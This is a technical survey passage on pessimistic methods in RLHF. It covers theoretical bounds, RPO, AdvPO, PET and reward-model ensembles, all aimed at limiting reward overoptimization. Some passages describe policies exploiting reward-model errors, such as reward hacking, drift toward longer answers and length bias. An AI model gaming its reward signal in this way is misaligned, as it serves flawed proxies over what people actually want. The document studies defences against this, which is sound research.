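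Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* that explicit pessimism still helps when the goal is KL-penalized reward. They subtract a margin from the learned reward and then take the best KL-penalized policy. The number of records needed is again of order $1/\epsilon$, but the exponential factor is replaced by $1/\beta$ times a coverage coefficient for only the best KL-penalized policy. Their main analysis assumes observed rewards, and they extend it to comparisons.

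The proof shows what the margin contributes. For a learned reward $g$ and true reward $r^\star$, the loss is at most

$$\frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi'}\big[(g - r^\star)^2\big],$$

where $\pi'$ is the best policy for some mixture of $g$ and $r^\star$. If $g$ is a plain estimate, $\pi'$ may favor responses that $g$ overrates, and the data may hardly cover those. If $g$ is a lower bound, all its errors are underestimates. Moving from $r^\star$ toward $g$ then takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors, so the average squared error is no greater under $\pi'$ than under the best policy. The data need to cover only the best policy.

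The best policy may be poorly covered by the data. Its density ratio to the reference policy can be as large as $e^{1/\beta}$, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor proportional to this ratio in the worst case. Kim and colleagues cite related results for Bradley-Terry preferences showing that every learner that starts from the reference policy needs exponentially many samples in $1/\beta$, even if it can collect new data. Pessimism therefore removes the exponential factor only when the best policy stays close to the data.

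Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out what happens to the pessimistic rule as the penalty weakens. With $S$ prompts, $A$ possible responses, observed rewards and a largest density ratio of $C$ for the best policy, the loss in KL-penalized reward is of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{SAC}{\beta n},\ \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\right\},$$

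up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. If $SAC = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the two expressions are equal at $\beta = 0.1$. Above that value, the curvature of the penalty gives the fast rate. Below it, the bound levels off at the ordinary $1/\sqrt n$ rate for a given $C$, while the bound for the greedy policy keeps growing exponentially. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reaches the $1/\epsilon$ rate, also with pessimism, for a penalty that uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

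Zhao and colleagues also show that if the objective subtracts a χ² penalty, a greedy learner, which uses no pessimism, needs only order $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ records, with no coverage coefficient. Both the learned policy and the best policy under this objective stay close to the reference, so data from the reference are informative about both. Coverage matters again when policies are judged on reward without the penalty. In Huang and colleagues' theorem, it appears as $\beta C^{\pi^\star}$, the penalty on the policy one would like to match.

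*On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) proves a bound on plain reward for linear rewards, using neither pessimism nor a penalty. To compare two responses, its algorithm, RL-LOW, writes the difference in their features as a weighted sum of feature differences from pairs that people judged. It chooses the weights that give the smallest estimated variance, then applies the same weights to the log-odds of the win rates and adds them up. It returns the response that comes out ahead. The expected loss is at most of order $e^{-\Omega(n/H)}$, where $H$ depends on how far the other responses fall short of the best, and no algorithm has a better exponent in general.

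RL-LOW needs two conditions for this. Each prompt must have a single best response, and the feature differences between compared responses must span the feature difference between any two responses, which means the data must cover every policy. Chen and Tan show that without the second condition, no algorithm can guarantee that the loss goes to zero. They also hold each pair's share of the comparisons fixed as $n$ grows. Zhu and colleagues' example violates this assumption because its crucial pair is compared only once. RL-LOW would also have to rely on that comparison and would make the same mistake as the greedy learner.

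Even when the conditions hold, the exponential rate may appear only with a lot of data. In the earlier example, with 900 comparisons of A with B and four of C with B, a greedy choice between A and C is wrong about 40 percent of the time if A's true reward is 0.3 higher than C's. With 100 times as many comparisons in the same proportions, the error rate falls to 0.5 percent, and with 400 times as many, it falls to about one in ten million.

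| Analysis | Explicit margin | Loss measured in | Data must cover | Effect of a weaker penalty on the data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | No | KL-penalized reward | Reference policy | Grows as $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$ |
| Zhao and colleagues, KL | Yes | KL-penalized reward | Best penalized policy | Grows as $1/\beta$ at fixed coverage |
| Ji and colleagues | Yes | KL-penalized reward | Best penalized policy | Grows as $1/\beta$, then levels off, at fixed coverage |
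| Zhao and colleagues, χ² | No | χ²-penalized reward | Reference policy | Grows as $1/\beta$ |
| Huang and colleagues | No, χ² penalty instead | Plain reward | Target policy | $\beta$ must suit the data and target |
| Chen and Tan | No | Plain reward | All feature differences | No penalty |

We can convert the greedy guarantee to plain reward to compare it with χPO's. A policy within $\epsilon$ of the best KL-penalized reward loses at most $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \epsilon$ in plain reward relative to any policy $\pi$. Suppose we want to come within 0.2 of a policy that always returns a response the reference gives one time in ten. That policy's KL divergence from the reference is 2.3. If we allow 0.1 for each term, $\beta$ must be about 0.043, and Wu and colleagues' bound then requires roughly $4\times10^{23}\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$ comparisons. For the same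 target, Huang and colleagues' bound requires about $55{,}000\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$, up to an unspecified constant.

The greedy bound is surely very loose, but some exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ is real. In the four-response example with $\beta = 0.043$, if neither rare response appears in the data and the fit favors the wrong one, the KL-penalized policy gives that response a probability of about one half or more for every $n$ up to 100,000.

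## How can a worst-case reward be trained against with neural networks?

A χ² penalty takes little compute to apply, but it doesn't use what a reward model has learned about similar responses. FREEHAND's confidence set does, but it is hard to search because each candidate is a whole neural network, and whether it belongs to the set depends on its likelihood over the entire dataset. The search must also restart whenever the policy changes, since every policy has its own worst case. The formula for the linear ellipsoid doesn't apply to a network with billions of weights, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the minimum.

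### From a constraint to a penalty

Zhan and colleagues suggest a standard way around this, a Lagrange multiplier. The adversary that picks the reward function may now choose any candidate, but it pays for a poor fit. Let $L(r)$ be the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices under $r$, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ be the policy that serves as the reference point. The problem becomes

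$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \eta\,\big[J(\pi;r) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{base}};r)\big] + L(r) \Big\},$$

where a larger $\eta$ means more pessimism. Gradient descent can work on an objective like this, because it has no constraint to check.

In the running example, A beat B in 540 of 900 comparisons and C beat B in three of four. Suppose B is the reference and the policy always returns the same response. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the worst-case reward is the one we would fit if $c$ of that response's wins had been losses, where $c$ is $\eta$ times the number of comparisons. With $c=1$, A's reward falls from 0.405 to 0.401, and C's falls from 1.099 to zero.

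The penalty only approximates the constraint. If the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic, the constraint lowers a policy's score by a fixed multiple of its standard error, while the penalty lowers it by a multiple of the standard error squared. A single value of $\eta$ can match the constraint for one policy, but it will lower the score too much for policies with larger standard errors and too little for those with smaller ones.

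### A supervised loss as an adversary

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add a KL penalty to this objective:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \eta\,\big[J(\pi;r) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{base}};r) - \beta\,\mathbb E_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] + L(r) \Big\}.$$

For rewards between 0 and $R$, with $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$ and a suitable $\eta$ of the same order, they prove that the loss relative to any target policy $\pi$ is at most

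$$\frac{\sqrt6}{4}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\mathbb E_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sqrt n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $C$ is FREEHAND's coverage coefficient with $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ as the reference. It appears squared because $\eta$ has to be set without knowing it.

This still requires a worst-case reward model for every policy. Liu and colleagues avoid that by exchanging the maximum and the minimum, so that the adversary picks the reward first and the policy responds. The best response to a given $r$ is the familiar KL-penalized policy $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and its penalized reward on a prompt is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. The adversary is left with

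$$\min_r \Big\{ \eta\;\mathbb E_{x,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y')\big] + L(r)\Big\}.$$

Now substitute DPO's expression for the reward, $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_r$. The terms in $Z_r$ cancel, and the bracket becomes $-\beta\log\pi_r(y'\mid x)$ plus a constant. The same substitution turns $L(r)$ into the DPO loss, so the developer can train the language model directly on

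$$\eta\beta\;\mathbb E_{x,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big] + L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi).$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which trains a model to imitate given responses. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) and train the model to imitate the preferred responses in the dataset. Imitation has this pessimistic effect because a policy can give those responses a low probability only if its implied reward is much higher for other responses.

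A small example has three responses and one comparison, in which *a* beat *b*. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of *a* and *b*, so it is lowest when *b* has probability zero, whatever the probability of *a*. A policy that returns *a* half the time and an untested bad response *c* the other half therefore minimizes this loss. The supervised term rules out that policy by pushing the probability of *a* to 1.

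### Why the order matters

The exchange requires conditions on the reward class, and the important one holds if the class is convex, meaning that the average of any two reward functions in it is also in it. Linear reward functions satisfy this, but the average of two neural networks is usually not a network of the same size and shape.

Huang and colleagues extend their four-response example to show that the guarantee can fail without convexity. In the example, $a_0$ is a decent response worth 0.5, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are rare responses. The class has two reward functions. The true one, $r_1$, gives $a_1$ a reward of 1 and $a_2$ a reward of 0, and $r_2$ reverses these rewards. (A second, easier prompt, on which the two functions agree, extends the result to large $\beta$.) Suppose neither rare response appears in the data, so both functions fit equally well.

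If the policy moves first, betting on $a_2$ is a bad idea because the adversary will answer with $r_1$, whereas always returning $a_0$ guarantees 0.5. If the adversary moves first, it must commit to $r_1$ or $r_2$, and the policy then bets on whichever rare response that function favors. Both choices are equally good for the adversary, so it may choose $r_2$, in which case the policy bets on the wrong response and is the same as the policy under DPO.

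The supervised loss can't be used to distinguish between $r_1$ and $r_2$, because their policies imitate the reference policy equally well. Both policies give $a_0$ and the other common response identical probabilities, and they treat the two rare responses symmetrically. Imitating the preferred responses in the data wouldn't help either, since none of them is rare. Huang and colleagues prove that, whatever the weight on the supervised loss, the method can fall short of $a_0$ by at least 1/16 when $\beta\le 1/(2\log n)$, and by at least a constant divided by $\log n$ when $\beta$ is larger. The shortfall of χPO on the same problem shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

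The missing candidate is the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$. It values $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ at 0.5 each and fits the data just as well. The adversary would choose it because the policy then gains nothing by preferring one of these actions to another. A large network might come close to representing such averages, so the two-function class probably overstates the problem. But nobody has shown that the set of reward functions implied by a language model is close enough to convex for the proof to apply.

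Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained the Mistral-based model on the UltraFeedback preference dataset (about 60,000 prompts) and the Gemma-based model on a smaller mixture, Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K. The baseline was DPO with the same settings. GPT-4 judged both public benchmarks and the head-to-head comparisons, which used 150 prompts per model.

| Measure | Mistral, RPO | Mistral, DPO | Gemma, RPO | Gemma, DPO |
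|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head win rate | 56.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| MT-Bench score (1 to 10) | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 23.3% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 15.4% |

RPO wins every comparison, but by small margins. The standard error of a win rate on 150 prompts is about 4 points, so neither head-to-head result would be convincing alone. RPO also kept the probability of the preferred responses much higher during training, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of less overoptimization. But the added loss trains the model to keep that probability high, so this is weak evidence about the quality of new responses. They selected $\eta = 0.005$ by comparing results on the test split, though on different prompts from those in the table.

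### One worst case for the whole policy

A second approach keeps the policy moving first and simplifies the adversary. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, freeze the trained reward model up to its last layer and let the adversary change only the final weights. The reward is then linear in the last layer's output $e(x,y)$, and the confidence set is once again an ellipsoid around the fitted weights $\hat\theta$. Their algorithm, AdvPO, maximizes

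$$\min_{\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_M\le b}\;\theta^\top g \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb E_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad g = \mathbb E_{\pi}[e(x,y)] - \mathbb E[e(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})],$$

where $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is an acceptable reference response, such as the preferred one in the dataset. The minimum is an exercise in Lagrange multipliers. Minimizing $\theta^\top g + \frac{\lambda}{2}(\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_M^2 - b^2)$ over $\theta$ gives $\theta = \hat\theta - M^{-1}g/\lambda$, and the constraint then fixes $\lambda = \|g\|_{M^{-1}}/b$. The worst-case value is $\hat\theta^\top g - b\,\|g\|_{M^{-1}}$, the same form as in the linear theory.

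During training, each response receives its fitted reward minus

$$\frac{b}{\|g\|_{M^{-1}}}\; e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} g .$$

This adjustment depends on $g$, the direction in which the policy as a whole has moved away from the reference responses. A response that goes further in that direction loses reward, and one that pulls the average back can gain some. The inverse matrix needs computing only once, so the adjustment adds little computation per response, and it doesn't require keeping several reward models in memory.

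Most practical methods instead subtract a separate margin from each response's estimated reward, usually based on how much an ensemble of reward models disagrees. Zhang and colleagues use the same triangle inequality as in the linear case to prove that this is more conservative, because the average of the response-level margins is at least as large as the policy-level margin.

Suppose nobody knows whether people like formal language, and a policy is more formal than the reference on half its prompts and equally less formal on the other half. Its average reward doesn't depend on whether people like formality, so the policy-level margin for this feature is zero, but response-level margins would penalize every response. If the policy instead departs from the reference in a different direction on each of 100 prompts, and these directions are unrelated and equally uncertain, the policy-level margin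 is a tenth of the average response-level margin.

The advantage disappears when all the differences point the same way. For example, if the policy gives longer answers on every prompt, the two margins are equal. Policy-level pessimism therefore penalizes scattered errors less, because they partly cancel, but penalizes systematic drift, as seen in reward hacking, just as much. It protects only the average, so a developer who worries about a single disastrous answer may prefer the stricter rule.

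AdvPO computes its ellipsoid from a matrix $M$ that sums $e\,e^\top$ over individual responses, whereas the matrix in the linear theory uses differences between compared responses. If the two responses in every pair had the same length, the ellipsoid could be narrow in the direction of length even though the comparisons can't measure how length affects reward. The confidence bound would then fail, and a policy could drift toward longer answers with too small a penalty for uncertainty. The supporting theorem also assumes an infinitely wide network, and AdvPO changes only the last layer, so it doesn't account for errors in the features.

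The experiments used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models as both policies and reward models. The data were TL;DR and Anthropic HH, a set of 170,000 dialogues with preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the first test, 13-billion-parameter gold reward models labeled the data, 30 percent of the labels were flipped at random, and the policies were trained without a KL penalty. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, led to overoptimization. AdvPO kept the gold score high, and its policy stayed closer to the initial one.

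A second test used the human labels and a KL penalty. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and three people voted whenever the two results conflicted or GPT-4 rated the pair a tie. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons are ties.

| AdvPO against | HH, 200 prompts: win / loss | TL;DR, 100 prompts: win / loss |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
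| PPO with reference responses subtracted | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Same features, response-level penalty | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| Three 3-billion-parameter reward models, response-level penalty | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

AdvPO beats every alternative, but the reference responses seem to account for much of its lead on TL;DR. Without them, it loses to the full method about as badly as plain PPO does. Comparing AdvPO with PPO that also subtracts the rewards of reference responses best isolates the adversary's effect, and AdvPO's lead there is less than two standard errors on each dataset. The third row comes closest to comparing policy-level with response-level pessimism, but the response-level version also lacked reference responses.

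The theory doesn't give a usable value for the ellipsoid's radius. Zhang and colleagues tried $b^2$ = 1, 5, 10 and 15, and chose based on whether uncertainty leveled off late in training and how high the learned reward rose on validation prompts. They also chose AdvPO's final checkpoint partly by its uncertainty, but PPO's by learned reward alone. Some of the difference between the two methods' results could therefore come from how the checkpoints were chosen.

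### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

RPO and AdvPO both keep the KL penalty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, try to do without it by putting all the pessimism into the reward model. Their method, called PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model by minimizing

$$J(\pi_r^{(m)};r) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}};r) + w\,L(r),$$

where $\pi_r^{(m)}$ is best-of-$m$ sampling with $r$ as the judge, and $w$ is the weight on fitting the comparisons.

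Best-of-$m$ makes the adversarial game much simpler because the policy needs no training. Every best-of-$m$ policy draws its candidates from the same base model, so none can earn more reward under $r$ than the one that selects by $r$. At each step, PET samples 64 responses to a prompt, takes the one with the highest score, and trains $r$ to lower that score relative to the score of a response from the reference policy. It also trains $r$ on a batch of recorded comparisons, which keeps the scores consistent with people's choices. The gradient can ignore how the selection would change with $r$ because the selected response already has the highest score under the current $r$.

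Xu and colleagues prove a bound like RPO's, but without the KL term, relative to any best-of-$m$ policy that the data cover. The proof has the same gap as RPO's. It treats the final reward model as the worst one for the final policy, but when the adversary moves first, a reward model that solves the game need not be the worst one for that policy. In Huang and colleagues' example, $r_2$ can solve that game, but $r_1$ is much worse for a policy that chooses $a_2$.

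Dropping the KL penalty creates another problem even when the reward class is convex, because a policy that maximizes the adversary's final reward may not have the best worst-case value. In the example with A, B and C, with B as the reference, $c=2$ and a policy that can mix responses, the adversary lowers C's reward from 1.10 to 0.40, where it ties with A. Lowering C alone any further wouldn't help the adversary, because the policy would switch to A. The policy with the best worst-case value returns A about 70 percent of the time and C 30 percent. But because A and C tie, a learner that greedily maximizes the final reward may return C every time. The KL penalty in RPO prevents this by leaving only one best policy for each reward function.

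In practice PET worked better than these objections might suggest. Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on TL;DR, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the summaries against human-written ones. With best-of-64, the pessimistic reward raised the win rate from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. The results with PPO are more striking:

| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate (KL divergence) | Without: win rate (KL divergence) |
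|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Removing the KL penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward and slightly improved the one trained on PET's. A policy far from the reference can evidently still be good, but a KL penalty penalizes it anyway. The theorem doesn't cover this policy, though. Best-of-64 makes no response more than 64 times as likely as under the base model, which limits its KL divergence from that model to $\log 64$, or 4.2. PPO moved the policy much further from the base model than the best-of-64 policies PET had trained the reward model against, and the reward model still worked.

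PET's advantage over the usual method, an ordinary reward with a KL penalty, is smaller. Their win rates against human summaries were about equal, at 40.8 percent for PET and 40.2 percent for the usual method, although the judge preferred PET's summaries 57 percent of the time when comparing the two directly. It preferred PET's summaries to DPO's 50.1 percent of the time. Against human summaries, χPO won 39.2 percent of the time, DPO 38.8 percent and RPO 34.0 percent, so RPO's small lead over DPO in its own experiments did not carry over to this task.

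Xu and colleagues also used IMDB, where the model continues a film review and another model scores how likely the continuation is to be positive. That second model also produced the preference labels, so its score is the true reward. PET scored 98.3 in the better of its two runs, and DPO scored 95.0. PET's two runs averaged 96.1, so its other run scored about 93.9, below DPO.

A later version of the work, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF* (2025), reports that the ordinary reward model favored long responses and that PET removed most of this bias. This fits the method, since if the highest-scoring of 64 samples tends to be needlessly long, PET lowers the scores of long responses until lowering them further would conflict with the preference comparisons.

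PET still has settings to choose by hand. The theoretical value of $w$ depends on the range of the true reward and the richness of the reward class, and a developer knows neither for a neural network. Xu and colleagues set $w = 10$, a value carried over from the original DPO work. They fine-tuned for one pass through the data at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-8}$, a hundredth of the rate they used for PPO. Training this short and slow may well stop before it reaches the minimum, in which case the learning rate and the number of steps also determine how pessimistic the reward model becomes.

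## How is a reward model's uncertainty measured and subtracted from its score?

Training against an adversary adds a second optimization problem to RLHF. Ensemble methods, which are more common, keep the training procedure unchanged and only lower a response's score when several reward models disagree about it.

### Building an ensemble

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues train five reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings but different random seeds. The seed determines the output layer's starting weights and the order of the training data. Each model gets all the comparisons because training on fewer would make it worse at predicting preferences. Other developers train each model on a bootstrap sample, drawn from the comparisons with replacement.

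In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied pretraining as well as fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, with seeds that changed both the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Pretraining several models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model several times, but it produces a more varied ensemble. Within each set of 25, the models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, two models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different responses, out of 16 sampled, more than half the time.

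Ideally, the members of an ensemble give similar scores where the comparisons determine the reward and different scores where they don't. The ensemble then acts as a small sample of the reward functions that fit the data, in place of FREEHAND's full confidence set.

A simple case shows how inaccurate this substitution can be. Suppose each member is a linear output layer on fixed features, trained by gradient descent until it converges. Every update is a combination of the feature differences in the data, so the weights keep their random starting values in any direction that no comparison tests. How much the members disagree there depends on how the developer initialized them. But if even a few comparisons test a direction, all members can converge to the same fit. In the earlier example, where C beat B in three of four comparisons, every member would put C's reward 1.099 above B's, so their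 disagreement would be zero even though the standard error is 1.155.

Bootstrap samples would reveal some of this uncertainty, since about a third of them would contain four wins for C and a fifth would contain only two. Large networks can fit the same data well in many ways, so training with different seeds produces more varied fits than in the linear case. Varying the seed still doesn't measure the chance variation in people's choices, because every ensemble member learns from the same choices.

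### Putting the scores on a common scale

Bradley-Terry rewards are fixed only up to a constant per prompt, so two ensemble members can predict the same preferences and still give very different scores. The table shows three members' scores for two responses, P and Q, before and after adding 2 to the first member's scores and subtracting 2 from the third's.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance |
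|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| P, shifted | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Q, shifted | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.67 |

No member's predicted preferences have changed, but the minimum and the variance now favor P instead of Q. Only the ranking by mean is unaffected, because the shifts change the mean equally for every response to the prompt.

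Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a small penalty to the training loss for each comparison,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2.$$

Centering pulls the average reward of the two compared responses toward zero without constraining their difference. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, calls this step crucial and often overlooked. Subtracting each member's reward for a common reference response would also remove its additive constant, and would match the reference point in the theory. Models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, don't have this problem.

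### Combining the scores

Let $R_1,\dots,R_K$ be the members' scores for one response, with mean $\hat\mu$ and variance

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K (R_i-\hat\mu)^2.$$

Coste and colleagues compare three rules:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \hat\mu, \qquad R_{\text{WCO}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{UWO}} = \hat\mu - \lambda\hat\sigma^2.$$

WCO stands for worst-case optimization and UWO for uncertainty-weighted optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues also try the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, $\hat\mu-\hat\sigma$. The chosen rule's output replaces the single reward model's score in best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

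Suppose five members score response 1 at 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and 2.1, and response 2 at 4.0, 3.5, 0.5, 3.8 and 1.2.

| Rule | Response 1 | Response 2 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.60 | Response 2 |
| Median | 2.00 | 3.50 | Response 2 |
| Minimum | 1.80 | 0.50 | Response 1 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.99 | 1.54 | Response 1 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.86 | 1.15 | Response 1 |

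The mean and the median are not pessimistic, and both rank response 2 higher. Its lead is larger under the median, which doesn't depend on how low the two lowest scores are. The variance rule also ranks response 2 higher when its weight $\lambda$ is below about 0.29.

Taking the minimum score across an ensemble of reward models requires no penalty weight, and the result is no higher than the true reward if at least one model doesn't overestimate it. But a larger ensemble lowers the expected minimum, much as a larger penalty weight would lower the estimate. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the minimum averages 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three models, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

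A standard deviation is in units of reward, so doubling all rewards doesn't change how $\hat\mu-\hat\sigma$ ranks responses. Doubling them quadruples the variance, so $\lambda$ would have to be halved to keep the ranking under $\hat\mu-\lambda\hat\sigma^2$ the same. Subtracting the variance also penalizes mild disagreement less, and severe disagreement more, than subtracting the standard deviation. With $\lambda=0.5$, the variance penalty is smaller than one standard deviation when $\hat\sigma$ is below 2 and larger when $\hat\sigma$ is above 2.

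Unlike the minimum, the variance and standard-deviation penalties can lower a response's reward when one member's score for it rises and no other member's score falls. For example, if the first member's score for response 2 rose from 4.0 to 5.0 and the others stayed the same, the reward would fall from 1.54 to 1.38 under the variance rule and from 1.15 to 1.12 under the standard-deviation rule.

### A formula that connects the rules

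Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one problem. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with distribution $p$. An adversary may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$, but pays for the change in KL divergence:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb E_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

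To solve this, define

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C}, \qquad C = \mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log p = \log Q^* + r/\beta + \log C$. Substituting this into the KL divergence turns the adversary's objective into

$$\mathbb E_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log C.$$

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero when $Q=Q^*$, so the minimum is

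$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is the same calculation that gives the best KL-penalized policy, but with the sign of the reward reversed, so the adversary shifts probability toward low rewards instead of high ones.

When $\beta$ is large, $e^{-r/\beta}$ is close to $1-r/\beta$, and the formula gives the mean. With an ensemble, $p$ puts probability $1/K$ on each member's score. The result then lies between the minimum score and the minimum plus $\beta\log K$, so it approaches the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks. For a Gaussian reward with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$,

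$$\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. The table applies both versions to the two responses above.

| $\beta$ | Matching $\lambda$ | Response 1, full formula | Response 2, full formula | Response 2, variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.39 |
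| 1 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.92 | 0.66 | −7.98 |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the variance rule already scores response 2 below the lowest score from any of the five members, which no weighted average of their scores could do. The full formula never goes below the lowest member's score, and its output never falls when a member's score rises.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the full formula depends heavily on the lowest score and tends to be too high with few members. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five members, its relative error is about 71 percent even if the members' scores are independent normal draws, and a 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

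They also propose setting $\beta$ equal to the weight on the KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference, which would leave no extra parameter to tune. This looks impractical at the usual settings. Coste and colleagues use a KL weight of 0.01 in many of their runs, which would imply $\lambda = 50$ and a score of about −103 for response 2. They actually set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and 0.1, which correspond to a $\beta$ of 1 and 5. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two weights serve different purposes and need not be equal, and suggest that tuning $\lambda$ may compensate for poorly calibrated variances.

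The formula's pessimism comes from the adversary, not from the uncertainty itself. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version that treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood that a response is optimal. This version gives $+\beta\log\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises the score of uncertain responses.

### Cheaper estimates

Five reward models need five times the memory and computation of one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by freezing each large weight matrix $W$ of a pretrained model and learning only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. Ensemble members share $W$, and each has its own $A$ and $B$. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train only 1.25 percent of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model this way in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*.

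Plain LoRA members turned out to be too similar, so a term added to training stacks the members' $A$ matrices and favors a high ratio of the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). If the rows within each matrix are orthogonal and of equal length, five matrices that share no directions give a ratio $\sqrt5$ times as high as five identical ones. The ensemble's disagreement rose more gradually with this term than without it, when disagreement rose quickly early in policy training and then no longer separated good responses from those of an overoptimized policy.

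Ensemble members with different weights can still make the same errors. The loss also fits the members' average score to the comparisons, rather than fitting each member separately. One member can be wrong about a comparison if the others compensate, so the spread in scores can come partly from members that don't fit the data on their own.

Zhai and colleagues take each response's standard deviation, subtract the average standard deviation of the responses seen so far, and then subtract a multiple of the result from the response's score. Centering the standard deviation this way keeps the typical penalty near zero. At any given moment, the centering shifts every response's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which response scores higher.

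*RewardUQ* describes other ways to estimate uncertainty while sharing most of the model. One trains several small networks on the output of a frozen language model and penalizes each for moving away from its random starting weights, which keeps their predictions different where there is little data. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, randomly switches off part of the last hidden layer, repeats this several times and measures how much the reward varies.

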